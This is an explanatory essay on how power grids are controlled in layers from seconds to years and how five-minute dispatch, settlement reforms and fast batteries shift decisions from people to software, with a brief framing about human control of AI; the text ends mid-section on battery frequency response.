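# How faster computation and markets merge the layers of grid control, and what this suggests about human control of AI

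## Why power grids are controlled in layers

An electric power grid connects generators to consumers through shared wires that store practically no energy, so generators have to supply whatever consumers draw at the moment they draw it. A stack of controllers keeps this balance, some acting within a fraction of a second, others once a day or once in several years. Each level is called a control layer, which has its own update interval and sends targets or limits to the faster layer below. Machines have long run the fast layers, leaving mostly the slow ones to people. Faster computers, shorter market intervals and batteries are now moving the boundary between them. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem with systems that act faster than people can approve their actions, and grid operation provides a long record of how people have handled it.

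### What frequency shows

Alternating current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Conventional generators produce this rhythm by spinning, and electromagnetic forces keep all those on one grid turning in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each grid as a single large machine. If consumers suddenly draw more power than the turbines supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. NERC compares this to the level in a town's water tanks, which drops whenever the town uses more water than the pumps deliver.

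Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in the grid, so a device at any power plant can measure the balance of the whole system without a message from a control centre. Frequency can fall only slightly before automatic relays start to disconnect customers. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) puts this threshold at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States, less than 1% below normal, and at 59.3 Hz in Texas.

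### The stack, from seconds to years

When a large power plant fails without warning, consumers go on drawing the same power, and at first the missing part comes from the kinetic energy of the generators that are still spinning. This stored energy is the grid's inertia. In the swing equation, the standard model of a generator's motion, the initial rate at which frequency falls equals the power shortfall divided by an inertia coefficient, so doubling the inertia halves this rate. Inertia slows the fall but cannot stop it, which gives mechanical equipment time to react, a few seconds according to Denholm and colleagues.

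That equipment is mostly the governor, a device on each generator that opens or closes the valve feeding the turbine as the local frequency changes. Governors provide primary control, the automatic local response that stops the frequency from changing further. They adjust power in proportion to the frequency error. With a typical setting (the "droop") of 5%, a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz, would change a generator's output by its full capacity, so an error of 0.03 Hz changes it by 1% of capacity. Primary control can only hold the grid at a steady, slightly wrong frequency, because if the frequency returned to exactly 60 Hz, the governors would withdraw their extra power and the shortfall would reappear.

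By then there is a further error to remove. Generators across the whole grid have responded to the failure, wherever it happened, and power now flows between regions that had not agreed to exchange it. Each region, called a balancing area, has an organisation responsible for its own balance. Automatic generation control (AGC), a central loop in that organisation's control centre, deals with both errors by driving one number to zero, the area control error (ACE):

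ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) + b × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The frequency bias, b, converts hertz into megawatts. In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of 500 MW per Hz has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW flows in, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. Its ACE is −10 + 500 × 0.01 = −5 MW, so it should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is already high. The area is taking 10 MW more than it bought, and its duty to help lower frequency accounts for only 5 MW of that.

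*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single number per area, the area control error (ACE), is enough. Whatever one area exports beyond its schedule, other areas import, so the exchange errors of all areas add up to zero. If every ACE is zero, the frequency terms must also add up to zero. Each of these terms is the frequency error multiplied by a positive bias, so the frequency error must be zero, and so must each area's exchange error.

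In its simplest form the AGC loop obeys

τ · dη/dt = −ACE

where η is the total correction in megawatts, which the control centre divides among the participating plants, and τ is a time constant. Simpson-Porco (2020), in *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control*, gives the usual range of τ as 30 to 200 seconds. Because the loop accumulates the error over time (it is an integral controller), it goes on adjusting until no error remains.

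AGC uses up participating plants' room to adjust their output. Economic dispatch restores that room by reassigning output among generators at the lowest cost possible within the network's limits. Dispatch can only use plants that are already running, and many take a long time to start. The National Academies' *Organizations and Markets in the Electric Power Industry* gives this as the reason all the organised North American power markets choose a day ahead which generators will run, by matching their offers against forecast demand. Forecasts can be wrong, so operators repeat this calculation, called unit commitment, as the day approaches. In the mid-2010s the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, did so at least every four hours. Planning is slower still, with utilities, grid operators and regulators deciding years ahead which lines and power plants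 will exist.

| Layer | Typical time | What it does | Who traditionally acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | slows the change of frequency | nobody; it is physics |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds, starting within the first few | stops the change | a governor on each generator |
| AGC | 1–10 minutes | restores frequency and scheduled exchanges | a central computer, with dispatchers adding corrections |
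| Economic dispatch | 10 minutes to hours | shares output at least cost | dispatchers, with growing help from computers |
| Unit commitment | a day ahead | chooses which plants run | people, working with optimization software |
| Planning | years ahead | chooses what to build | people |

The times in the upper four rows are approximate and follow NERC, which lists reserve and dispatch functions together in one row, "tertiary control". *A multiplex, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (Strenge, Schultz and colleagues, 2020) places primary control at seconds, the restoring layer at minutes and the economic layer at quarter-hours.

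Primary control has never depended on human decisions, because governors act independently of system operators and much faster than operators could. AGC computers also send out corrections without human approval, recalculating the ACE at least every six seconds. Strenge and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that everything slower than primary control is "typically subject to active human decisions". AGC is the layer where human and automatic control meet. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) defines secondary control, the wider category that includes AGC, as coming from "either manual or automated dispatch", and NERC's 2021 text still counts the dispatcher's manual adjustments as part of secondary control.

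### Why each layer waits for the one below

Control engineers make each layer much slower than the one below, so that the lower layer settles before the upper one acts again. This is called timescale separation.

In a simple model of a power plant, the output follows its command through two successive lags, T1 for the valve and T2 for the turbine. (With a single lag of 10 seconds, the output covers about 63% of the distance to a new target in the first 10 seconds.) An integral controller like AGC compares the output with the target and adjusts the command at a pace set by τ, where a larger τ means a slower controller. If τ is too small, the controller keeps adding corrections before the measured output reflects those of the last few seconds. The output overshoots, the controller reverses too late, and each swing is larger than the one before.

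Where that begins follows from the characteristic equation of the loop, whose roots s determine whether a disturbance grows or fades:

τ·T1·T2·s³ + τ·(T1 + T2)·s² + τ·s + 1 = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the textbook test for such polynomials, every disturbance fades if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the first and the last. That gives τ²·(T1 + T2) > τ·T1·T2, or

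τ > T1·T2 / (T1 + T2)

Two lags of 10 seconds require a τ above 5 seconds. With two lags of 1 second, 0.5 seconds is enough.

Nobody would want to run a plant close to that limit. With the 10-second lags and τ just above 5 seconds, the output would swing with a period of about a minute and take very long to settle. For two equal lags, the oscillation disappears only when τ is at least 6.75 times the lag, which is 67.5 seconds for the slow plant and 6.75 seconds for the fast one. The slow plant's figure is well inside the range that AGC systems use. Both the limit and this threshold shrink in proportion to the lags, so equipment that is ten times faster permits an upper layer that is ten times faster.

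Delays in measurement and communication have to shrink too. In a set of solar, wind and battery plants that Dall'Anese and colleagues cite, commands took between 9 and 750 milliseconds to arrive. A 750-millisecond delay alone requires a τ of about 0.48 seconds, nearly as much as the two 1-second lags require. Past a certain point, a faster turbine or inverter helps little unless the data link also gets faster.

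A real grid has thousands of lags, so no one can write a simple inequality for it. Simpson-Porco proved the general version in 2020. If the smallest AGC time constant in any area is large enough, the interconnected grid has a single operating point to which it returns after a small disturbance, and every ACE goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the grid is stable under primary control alone and that each area has enough adjustable capacity to cover its own imbalance. It leaves out losses on the lines between areas and the small band of frequency error within which governors do not react. It also gives no value for "large enough", but operators have in effect chosen one by keeping AGC very slow.

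Because the upper layer acts slowly, it needs little information about the grid. A detailed model of a transmission network can have tens of thousands of variables, and Simpson-Porco remarks that the precise model "is never known in reality". Once the fast dynamics have settled, only a few numbers per area matter to the upper layer: the time constant, the bias, and the area's frequency response, meaning the megawatts its generators and loads contribute per hertz of error. A poor estimate of the frequency response does not endanger stability, since the stability result holds for any positive bias, but it worsens performance, because an area with a badly chosen bias partly reacts to its neighbours' disturbances. *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* (2021) concludes that the theory agrees with existing practice, in which balancing authorities each tune their own AGC systems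 without coordinating.

Dall'Anese and colleagues tested the shortcut in a simulation. They joined two copies of a standard 39-node test grid, gave both areas a τ of 64 seconds, set one bias 20% too high and the other 10% too low, and raised demand in one area by 50 MW. After the initial transient, a model with a single AGC variable for each area closely matched one that kept the generator dynamics. The test is modest because the richer model was itself a simplified linear one, but it shows how much detail the upper layer can do without when it moves slowly.

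Engineers have long largely agreed that AGC should be slow. Simpson-Porco calls the slowness both intentional and necessary, and quotes an earlier work that says a faster response is "neither possible nor desired". These are separate claims, and one may stop holding before the other. The claim that a faster response is impossible rests on slow turbines, communication delays and uncertain models, and at least the turbines are being replaced by inverters, the power electronics that connect batteries, solar panels and many wind turbines to the grid. The claim that it is undesirable rests on AGC's purpose, which is to rebalance the grid smoothly between one dispatch and the next. If dispatch speeds up, the interval AGC has to cover gets shorter.

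### How the layers came about

Layered grid control grew out of engineering practice rather than theory. Christiaan Huygens devised the fly-ball governor in the 17th century, James Watt put it on steam engines in the 18th, and electric utilities adopted the principle for their generators. Early alternating-current systems with several generators in parallel still needed a lot of skilled manual work to stay stable.

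Interconnection added the next layer. An isolated utility must keep enough capacity on standby to replace its largest unit. Neighbouring utilities that connect their grids can share that reserve, and a failure disturbs the larger grid less. In 1927 three utilities began pooling their generation in what became PJM, which now operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. But connected utilities also had to keep frequency steady together and hold each other to agreed exchanges of power. Nathan Cohn and Robert Brandt independently proposed the scheme behind the ACE, which needs only measurements that each area can take itself. Utilities have used AGC since the late 1940s, some seventy years before the formal proof of its stability on an interconnected nonlinear grid.

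Utilities first traded electricity by changing the scheduled exchange in the ACE calculation, so that the automatic loop delivered the power. By the 1980s, according to the National Academies, computers were matching offers to buy and sell electricity every hour. Federal orders in 1996 and 1999 opened the transmission lines to competitors, and independent operators then took over much of the dispatch and commitment through markets.

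Reliability rules became mandatory over the same period. The industry founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout cut off power to 30 million people, and its standards stayed voluntary for decades. After a much larger blackout in 2003, Congress provided for enforceable standards, and federal regulators approved a first set of 83 in 2007. So people were writing more of the rules that machines and their owners had to follow, even as machines took over more of the minute-to-minute work.

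### Two ways to speed up, and four kinds of decision

An operator who wants a faster grid can shorten a layer or merge layers. Shortening means running the same calculation more often, for example dispatching every five minutes instead of every hour. Merging means replacing two separate calculations with one that makes both decisions at once. Dall'Anese and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of current research, between work that improves controllers within the existing layers and work that moves functions from one layer to another, which they call time-scale compression. They expect compression to save money, follow changes in supply and demand more closely, and reduce the work left to reserves. They add that a controller can safely use faster equipment only if its design accounts for the physical dynamics and limits that designers could ignore when the layers were separate.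 Some newer controllers do without the separation entirely.

A shortened layer still passes a target to the layer below, and a person can in principle check that target first, though with less time. Merging two layers removes this handover, and with it a natural place for a person to check the result.

Following such changes requires more specific terms than "human control", because people in a control room make at least four kinds of decision. Action decisions determine what to do now, such as raising a plant's output by 20 MW. Approval decisions determine whether to accept an action that a machine or a colleague has proposed. Rule decisions set the objective, limits and prices under which a machine works. Intervention decisions determine when to override or stop the machine.

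AGC makes the action decisions every few seconds, without anyone approving each one. People still choose the bias, the time constant and the shares of the participating plants, and a dispatcher can make manual corrections. The same shift happened much earlier with governors, which respond within a few seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Both examples suggest that speed takes action and approval away from people together and leaves them in charge of the rules. But these are narrow tasks with a single measurable error to correct, whereas dispatch and commitment require weighing costs, forecasts and risks that are much harder to put into a formula. It is unclear whether people will lose all four kinds of decision, or only some, as those slower layers speed up and merge.

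## From hourly to five-minute dispatch and settlement

Of the slower layers, economic dispatch has sped up most. The move from hourly to five-minute operation involved shortening three intervals, often many years apart. The dispatch interval is how often the grid operator sends plants new output targets. The pricing interval is how often it calculates a price, usually in the same computer run. The settlement interval is the period over which it adds up energy and averages prices before it pays generators and bills buyers.

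Australia's main electricity market has issued new dispatch targets every five minutes since it opened in December 1998, but it settled payments by the half hour until October 2021. Several large American operators dispatched every five minutes and settled by the hour well into the 2010s. Computers were therefore calculating five-minute targets long before these markets paid by the same interval. The delay matters for who decides, because a plant's owner still chooses whether to follow a target, and the settlement rules largely determine whether following it pays.

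### What a shorter interval saves

Suppose demand rises steadily by 600 MW over an hour, or 10 MW a minute. An operator who schedules the whole hour at its average demand has 300 MW too much at the start and 300 MW too little at the end. Regulation, the generating capacity that AGC moves up and down, has to cover the difference. If the operator instead sets a new target every five minutes at that interval's average demand, the target is never off by more than 25 MW, because demand rises by only 50 MW within each interval.

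For a steady ramp of r megawatts per minute and an interval of T minutes, the largest error is r·T/2 and the average size of the error is r·T/4. Both shrink in proportion to the interval.

| Interval | Largest error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| 30 minutes | 150 MW | 75 MW |
| 15 minutes | 75 MW | 37.5 MW |
| 10 minutes | 50 MW | 25 MW |
| 5 minutes | 25 MW | 12.5 MW |

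Real operators save less than this, partly because the example assumes a perfect forecast. If the dispatch computer instead used a demand reading that was five minutes old, its target would start 50 MW too low and end 100 MW too low. Demand also fluctuates from minute to minute, which a five-minute target cannot correct. Finally, the example assumes that plants produce as much power as the operator tells them to, which they often did not do in the first American markets.

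### California's ten-minute plan

In early 2000 the California Independent System Operator, which had run most of the state's grid for about two years, was preparing to dispatch and settle every ten minutes. *Market Redesign 2000*, a memo by three of the operator's managers, explains why (Fluckiger, Lazic and Fuller, 2000). Regulation had amounted to 1 to 1.5% of demand before the state restructured its electricity industry, and now averaged about 5%.

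The managers blamed two things. Plants moved from one hour's schedule to the next in whatever way suited their owners, and the operator measured and paid for their response by the hour even though it could instruct them in any ten-minute interval. A plant called on in the first ten minutes could deliver the energy in any of the next five intervals and receive the same money. Some owners also "chased the price", producing more than their schedule whenever they expected a good hourly price, whether or not the grid needed the power then. Response was so poor that operators often had to call for two to seven times the energy an imbalance required. The operator sent instructions through an automated system, but Fluckiger and colleagues pointed out that this only ensured that the instructions arrived.

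They wanted plants to move between hourly schedules along a smooth ramp, from ten minutes before the hour to ten minutes after it. If demand in the example above keeps rising at the same pace into the next hour, this ramp would cut the hourly schedule's largest error from 300 MW to 200 MW. Ten-minute targets would cut it to 50 MW if plants followed them.

The memo estimated savings of $160–220 million a year. The managers assumed that regulation needs would fall by a third to a half and that the projected annual bill of $240 million would fall by the same share, saving $80–120 million. Better response to instructions would save another $67–84 million. Ending "stuck" prices would save the remaining $15 million or so. A price got stuck when the operator had accepted an import for the full hour and could not cancel it once it was no longer needed, so the import's high price stayed in force.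 Human judgement sometimes made this worse, because operators who feared a stuck price accepted too few imports and had to buy more expensive power at home.

All of this was forecast by an organisation arguing for its own proposal, and it assumed the fall in regulation rather than testing it. The state's history makes the fall plausible, since the same region had managed with a quarter of the regulation only a few years earlier. But that history also suggests that the hourly interval was only part of the problem. Utilities had previously dispatched plants they owned, so no one stood to gain by ignoring the dispatcher. The plan had little support among market participants, and a group that included two of the state's largest utilities proposed a simpler design with a single price per interval. The operator intended to start on 1 August 2000. By 2016 it was dispatching and settling every five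 minutes.

### Five-minute prices and hourly payment

Hirst (2001), in *Real-Time Balancing Operations and Markets*, described the same incentive more generally: generators can profit by ignoring dispatch signals when an operator sets a price every few minutes but settles by the hour. For example, a plant might cost $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, while the price is $30 in the first half of the hour and $90 in the second. The dispatch computer then calls on the plant only in the second half.

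| Profit per MW of capacity | Owner follows dispatch | Owner runs the whole hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly settlement, at the average price of $60 | $5 | $10 |
| Settlement at the dispatch interval | $20 | $10 |

Hourly settlement pays the owner $60 for every megawatt-hour, no matter when in the hour it is delivered, so the owner doubles the profit by ignoring the dispatch instruction and running for the whole hour. When each part of the hour has its own price, following the instruction is twice as profitable as running throughout.

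An operator can also deal with disobedience through penalties, or through side payments ("uplift") to owners who lose money by complying. Hirst hoped that good real-time markets would let system operators "largely replace command-and-control rules with market signals". Under this approach, the people making the rule decisions described in the previous section write fewer instructions about what plants must do and more formulas for what plants earn, and owners decide how to respond.

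The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in most of the United States, shortened the intervals in two steps. Order 764, issued in 2012, required transmission companies to let their customers change schedules every 15 minutes instead of every hour, mainly to benefit wind and solar plants. In June 2016, FERC issued Order 825, *Settlement Intervals and Shortage Pricing in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2016), which requires operators to settle energy as often as they dispatch it, reserves as often as they price them, and exchanges with neighbouring regions as often as they schedule them. It also requires them to apply shortage prices in any interval with a shortage, however brief. Previously, some markets reflected a shortage in prices only after it had lasted a minimum time.

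When FERC issued Order 825, all six grid operators under its authority already dispatched every five minutes, but three still settled payments by the hour. The order did not make dispatch faster.

| Market | Dispatch | Settlement in 2016 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | |
| New York | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | |
| Southwest Power Pool | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, since 2014 | |
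| New England | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes from March 2017 |
| Midcontinent (MISO) | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes, planned for July 2018 |
| PJM | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes, first planned for February 2018 |
| Texas | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | outside FERC's authority |
| Australia | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes from October 2021 |

The dates for the Southwest Power Pool, New England and MISO come from PCI Energy Solutions, a software vendor, and the date for PJM comes from PJM's *5-Minute Settlements*. New England had asked for the change before the order took effect. ISO New England's *FERC approves change to five-minute settlement of real-time markets* explained that plants able to react within the hour had too little reason to do so when they were paid an hourly average. The operator's *Subhourly Real-Time Settlement* adds that the old rules tended to underpay storage.

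Order 825 cites a calculation by Potomac Economics, which monitors the MISO market for abuses. It recalculated the payments for 2014 and found that fossil-fuelled plants had received $35 million less than they would have under five-minute settlement. Uplift made up only a fifth of that shortfall. Wind farms and other non-fossil plants had received slightly more than they would have under five-minute settlement. Since wind farms cannot raise their output when the price jumps, an hourly average overstates what their power was worth. Potomac Economics also described how owners resist dispatch less openly, by declaring a narrower operating range or a slower ramp than their plant can manage. The dispatch computer then works correctly with false limits, and a person at the plant has in effect made the decision.

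Of the 30 commenters who addressed the proposal, 27 supported it. California's operator objected to one part because it buys reserves every 15 minutes and saw good reasons to keep settling them at that interval. FERC (2016) noted in its announcement that the order's new interval applies to everyone who supplies power, including customers who sell reductions in their demand, but not to ordinary demand.

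None of this shows how much regulation a shorter interval saves. California's figure is a forecast, and the MISO calculation measures who gained and lost on payments, assuming that nobody changed their behaviour. A consumer group told FERC that costs fell in the Southwest Power Pool when it moved to settlement within the hour. But on the same day in March 2014, the operator also opened a day-ahead market and took over balancing from its member utilities, and either change could have lowered costs on its own.

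Europe shortened a slower layer in October 2025, when its coupled day-ahead market began setting a price for each quarter hour instead of each hour. In the ramp example, this reduces the largest error in the day-ahead schedule from 300 MW to 75 MW. The effect on regulation is probably smaller, because companies in Germany and several other countries could already correct an hourly position by trading quarter hours later.

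### Australia's half-hour average

Australia offers a cleaner test, since dispatch stayed at five minutes and only settlement changed. The National Electricity Market covers the eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs it, and the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes its rules. In the 1990s its designers knew that five-minute settlement would be more efficient, but thought the meters and computers of the time could not support it. They settled each half hour at the average of its six dispatch prices:

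S = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + D5 + D6) / 6

AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Five Minute Settlement) Rule 2017* (2017) describes two ways in which generators exploited this average. In one, a company that had already sold plenty of energy in the first four or five intervals created a late price spike by moving its remaining capacity to a very high price. If the last dispatch price then jumped, the average rose, and the company was paid more for everything it had sold in that half hour.

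The second strategy followed an early price spike. Once one interval had a very high price, the half-hour average was bound to be high, so every plant that could still start tried to sell as much as possible in the remaining intervals. Owners moved their capacity from the highest price bands to the lowest, often far below cost, to make sure the computer dispatched it. Traders called this "piling in".

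At the time, the market price could range from minus A$1,000 to A$14,700 per MWh. WattClarity's *5-minute settlement*, by Warwick Forster, a consultant who had worked for the AEMC on the rule change, gives the example of a half hour with one five-minute interval at the maximum price and five at the minimum, which averages A$1,617 per MWh. A plant that started only after the spike received that average for energy that the dispatch computer was pricing at minus A$1,000 because there was already too much of it.

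Price spikes clustered in the first and last of the six intervals, which fits this account. If they came only from changes in supply and demand, they should fall fairly evenly across the intervals, with a few exceptions such as when timers switch on water heaters at 11 p.m. According to the AEMC, traders didn't have to collude, because they could all see the half-hour boundaries and guess what the others would do around them. In July 2016, a rule on "bidding in good faith" required companies that changed their bids late to keep new records. Early spikes then overtook late ones.

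On 10 February 2017, four companies each moved between 15 MW and 480 MW of capacity from near the maximum price to near the minimum, and all gave the mismatch between dispatch and settlement as their reason. The AEMC called such behaviour commercially reasonable but objected to the result. On 21 March, prices in South Australia spiked in five consecutive half hours, and each time generators then lowered their offer prices to be dispatched. In the 2016/17 financial year, the five-minute price in that state differed from the half-hour price by an average of A$41 per MWh, or 38% of the average price. In Queensland the difference was 40%.

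In December 2015, Sun Metals, a zinc producer in Queensland, asked for a rule to settle payments every five minutes, as often as the market's computer made dispatch decisions. Under half-hourly settlement, the company had to cut its consumption for the whole half hour to avoid paying for a five-minute price spike. WattClarity's *Five Minute Settlement (from 1st October 2021)* traces the debate over this "5/30 issue" back to 2003. The AEMC approved the change in November 2017 and gave companies more than three years to replace meters and software. After a further delay, the rule took effect on 1 October 2021, more than 18 years after the debate began.

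Two of the opponents' objections matter for what happened later. Owners of gas plants said their units could not start within five minutes and would miss the spikes. Major Energy Users, a group of large industrial customers, thought that generators piling in after a spike was good for buyers because it lowered prices for the rest of the half hour. The AEMC replied that it was better to ask why the spike had occurred. It also turned down requests for detailed modelling, saying the result would depend on too many assumptions. Instead, it argued that a price fall of just A$0.50 per MWh would save almost A$100 million a year.

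### What changed for batteries

Batteries had the most to gain, because they can reach full output within a single interval and cannot keep it up for long. WattClarity compares the two rules for a half hour in which the first five prices lie between A$40 and A$60 and the last one jumps unexpectedly to A$14,700. The battery discharges only in the last interval. Half-hour settlement pays it the average, A$2,494 per MWh, and five-minute settlement the full A$14,700. A battery of 1 MW delivers a twelfth of a megawatt-hour in five minutes, so it earns about A$208 in the one case and A$1,225 in the other. (The article's own figures per megawatt are twice as high, because it divides by six.)

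In a second case the price is minus A$1,000 in the first two intervals and A$14,700 in the last, with ordinary prices in between. A 1 MW battery does what the grid needs if it charges in the first two, when there is too much power, and discharges in the last. Under five-minute settlement it earns about A$1,390, because the market pays it to charge when the price is negative. Under half-hour settlement it buys and sells at the average price of A$2,146, and it loses about A$180 because it bought twice as much energy as it sold.

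Forster then ran a simple trading algorithm over eight and a half years of actual prices. Five-minute settlement would have added as much as A$421,000 per MWh of storage for a South Australian battery that can discharge fully in half an hour. He acknowledged that the algorithm knew every price in advance, which no trader does. A more serious problem, which a reader raised in the comments, is that those prices came from bidding under half-hour settlement, and the new rule was meant to change how people bid.

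### What the first evaluations found

Mwampashi, Sklibosios Nikitopoulos and Rai (2022), in *From 30- to 5-Minute Settlement Rule in the NEM*, studied the level and volatility of prices in each state and the spot-market revenue of each type of generator during the first eight months after the change. Nikitopoulos and Mwampashi summarised the results for general readers in UTS's *First look at the new settlement rule of Australia’s electricity market* (2023).

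The rule had little immediate effect, but over the eight months it raised average prices in Queensland, New South Wales and Tasmania, with no significant effect in Victoria or South Australia. Most commentators had expected prices to settle down. The researchers' explanation, which is close to what Major Energy Users had warned of, is that after a spike generators no longer had a reason to offer power at very low prices for the rest of the half hour. Batteries earned more, as predicted. Black coal generators also earned more, which surprised the researchers, who suspect the generators had adapted their operations and bids. Gas revenue barely changed, perhaps because the category includes both fast and slow plants.

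The study found no measurable effect on price volatility. UTS presents this as a sign that the rule may have kept prices stable, then says that prices have been more stable, which does not follow. If the rule left volatility unchanged, it did not disturb the market, but it did not calm it either, which was one of the reform's aims.

It is harder to judge how far to trust the price result. The rule took effect in every state on the same day, so no part of the market kept the old rule for comparison. Any estimate therefore depends on what prices would otherwise have been, and coal and gas became much more expensive during the study period, which ended just before AEMO suspended the whole market in June 2022. By contrast, a second study, cited in the New Zealand Electricity Authority's *Could Kiwi Consumers Benefit from 5-Minute Settlement?*, estimated that prices in the first three months were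 about 4.9% lower than they would otherwise have been. The two results could both be right if generators needed several months to find new strategies. The same pattern would also appear if the longer study did not fully remove the effect of rising fuel costs.

The evidence on batteries is firmer, since it also comes from later years. In the first three months of the new rule, they still earned 68% of their gross revenue from services that steady the frequency. By early 2025, according to the Electricity Authority, 93% came from arbitrage (charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive). Such profits attract competitors, and in the second quarter of 2026 the gap between the prices at which batteries bought and sold averaged A$51 per MWh, 85% less than a year earlier, according to AEMO figures reported in Energy-Storage.news' *'One market into many'*. By then, discharging batteries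 set the price in 46% of intervals during the evening peak. Five-minute settlement is unlikely to account for all of this, because batteries also became much cheaper over those years.

Faster computers had made shorter settlement intervals possible, but New Zealand's regulator reviewed this record in 2026 and decided to keep half-hour settlement for now. The country's hydroelectric plants follow demand easily, and its five-minute prices had been getting less volatile. Its rules already restrict how late generators may change their offers, which limits the kind of gaming seen in Australia. The regulator put the cost of switching at around NZ$100 million, based partly on an estimate of at least A$500 million for Australia, and could not identify a clear benefit to consumers. New Zealand normally dispatches every five minutes, but in the quiet early hours of the morning the operator may issue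 targets only once per half hour.

### Who makes the bids

Five-minute settlement changed little about who decides within AEMO, the market operator, because its computer already set each plant's output in every interval. The larger change was for the companies that bid.

Generating companies used to submit offers for 48 half-hour intervals a day and now submit them for 288 five-minute intervals. A company can divide each generating unit's capacity among ten price bands. It fixes the ten prices for the day but can rebid, moving quantities between the bands as conditions change. A complete daily offer for one unit can therefore contain 2,880 quantities, up from 480. A trader who wanted to reconsider five units in every interval would have to make a decision every minute, day and night.

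Battery owners in particular leave bidding to software. Tesla's Autobidder, for instance, submits and revises bids without a person approving each one. The number of rebids is therefore a poor measure of how much people decide, because one change to the program's settings can alter thousands of them.

The decision that software makes most often is whether to sell now or wait. Say a battery has one interval's worth of energy left and the price is A$300. The program estimates a 3% chance of a spike to A$14,700 later in the evening, and expects to get A$80 if no spike comes. Waiting is worth

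0.03 × 14,700 + 0.97 × 80 ≈ A$519 per MWh

on average, so a program that maximises expected revenue holds on to the energy. In 97 evenings out of 100, however, the owner ends up with A$80 instead of A$300. An owner with loan payments to meet might reasonably prefer the A$300. The program can repeat this calculation every five minutes with AEMO's latest forecast, but it cannot work out how much risk the owner ought to take. Someone has to choose that, along with how hard to wear the battery and how far to trust the forecast.

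Contracts complicate the choice. Many generators sell caps, under which they pay the buyer the difference whenever the spot price exceeds A$300. If the price spikes to A$14,700, a company that has sold a cap owes A$14,400 for every megawatt-hour the cap covers. It can pay this from its own sales if its battery is still charged, but otherwise it bears the full loss. The right bid therefore depends on contracts that people negotiated months earlier, and a program that doesn't account for them will bid badly, however fast it runs.

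Under the new rule, people who run slower equipment have to make decisions earlier. Almost all gas and hydro plants need more than five minutes to reach full output from a cold start. Under half-hour settlement, an operator could see an early spike, start the unit and still earn the high average price. Now the operator has to start the unit before the spike, based on a forecast, or miss it. The same applies to factories that cut their demand by hand. A manager who saw a high price in the first interval used to have up to 25 minutes to cut consumption and still save money at that price.

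ERM Power, an electricity retailer, had warned that the rule would "all but destroy" this kind of response, while the AEMC expected customers to automate it. Four years after the change, the Electricity Authority described customer participation in the Australian market as still low. That is less than the AEMC had hoped for, but it doesn't prove ERM Power right. In New Zealand, large industrial users told the regulator that safety and their production processes left them little ability to vary demand every five minutes, so automation would not help all of them.

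People also check bidding after the event. Companies must give reasons for their rebids and may not make false or misleading offers. This lets the Australian Energy Regulator, which enforces the market's rules, examine suspicious cases without approving any bid in advance. These reviews move at a human pace, and the report on the rebids of 10 February 2017 came out twelve weeks later, on 5 May.

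## Batteries that respond to frequency in under a second

The batteries that gained from five-minute settlement also help stop sudden drops in frequency, which requires a much faster response. When a large power plant fails, frequency starts to fall at once, and the next dispatch targets can be several minutes away. Governors have traditionally stopped the fall, but they have less time to do it on a grid with fewer spinning generators, so operators now pay batteries to respond within a second.

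### How much time there is

The energy in a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so a rotor that loses 1% of its speed gives up about 2% of its energy. If E is the energy stored in all the rotors on a grid and ω is their speed, a small change in speed changes the energy by

dE = 2E · dω/ω

After a failure the rotors supply the missing power, ΔP, so E shrinks by ΔP every second. Frequency is proportional to speed, which gives the rate at which it begins to fall:

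rate of fall = f0 · ΔP / (2E)

where f0 is the normal frequency. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1,000 MW while its rotors hold 100,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s). Frequency falls by 50 × 1,000 / 200,000 = 0.25 Hz per second, and if nothing responds it is 1 Hz below normal after 4 seconds. With half the stored energy it gets there in 2 seconds.

The 100,000 MW·s stored in the rotors is about 28 MWh, and they give up only 4% of it, a little over 1 MWh, when frequency falls by 1 Hz. So a battery can help with little energy if it delivers that energy quickly. On the grid with half the stored energy, frequency drops 0.5 Hz in the first second, which is as much as British rules allow after an ordinary failure.

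The fall in frequency slows sooner than the formula suggests, because motors draw slightly less power as they slow and some generators respond during the fall.

### From a frequency reading to megawatts

An inverter has no heavy rotor that slows down with the grid. Its controller measures the voltage at its terminals, works out the frequency, and sets the power according to a curve that engineers have programmed in advance. Inside a deadband around the normal frequency, the curve asks for no response. Beyond it, power changes in proportion to the frequency error, with a slope that depends on the droop, until the inverter reaches its limit:

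change in output = rated power × (frequency error − deadband) / (droop × f0)

The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a battery that began operating in South Australia in late 2017, could discharge at 100 MW and charge at 80 MW. *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (Besanko, 2022), a judgment on the battery's settings, gives its droop as 1.7% and its registered response as 41 MW at 49.5 Hz. The market operator's incident report, *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (AEMO, 2019), gives a response of 100 MW at 49 Hz. Both responses fit a deadband of 0.15 Hz, which is also the edge of the band that Australia treats as normal. With that deadband, the droop formula yields 100 × 0.35 / 0.85 = 41 MW at 49.5 Hz and 100 MW at 49 Hz.

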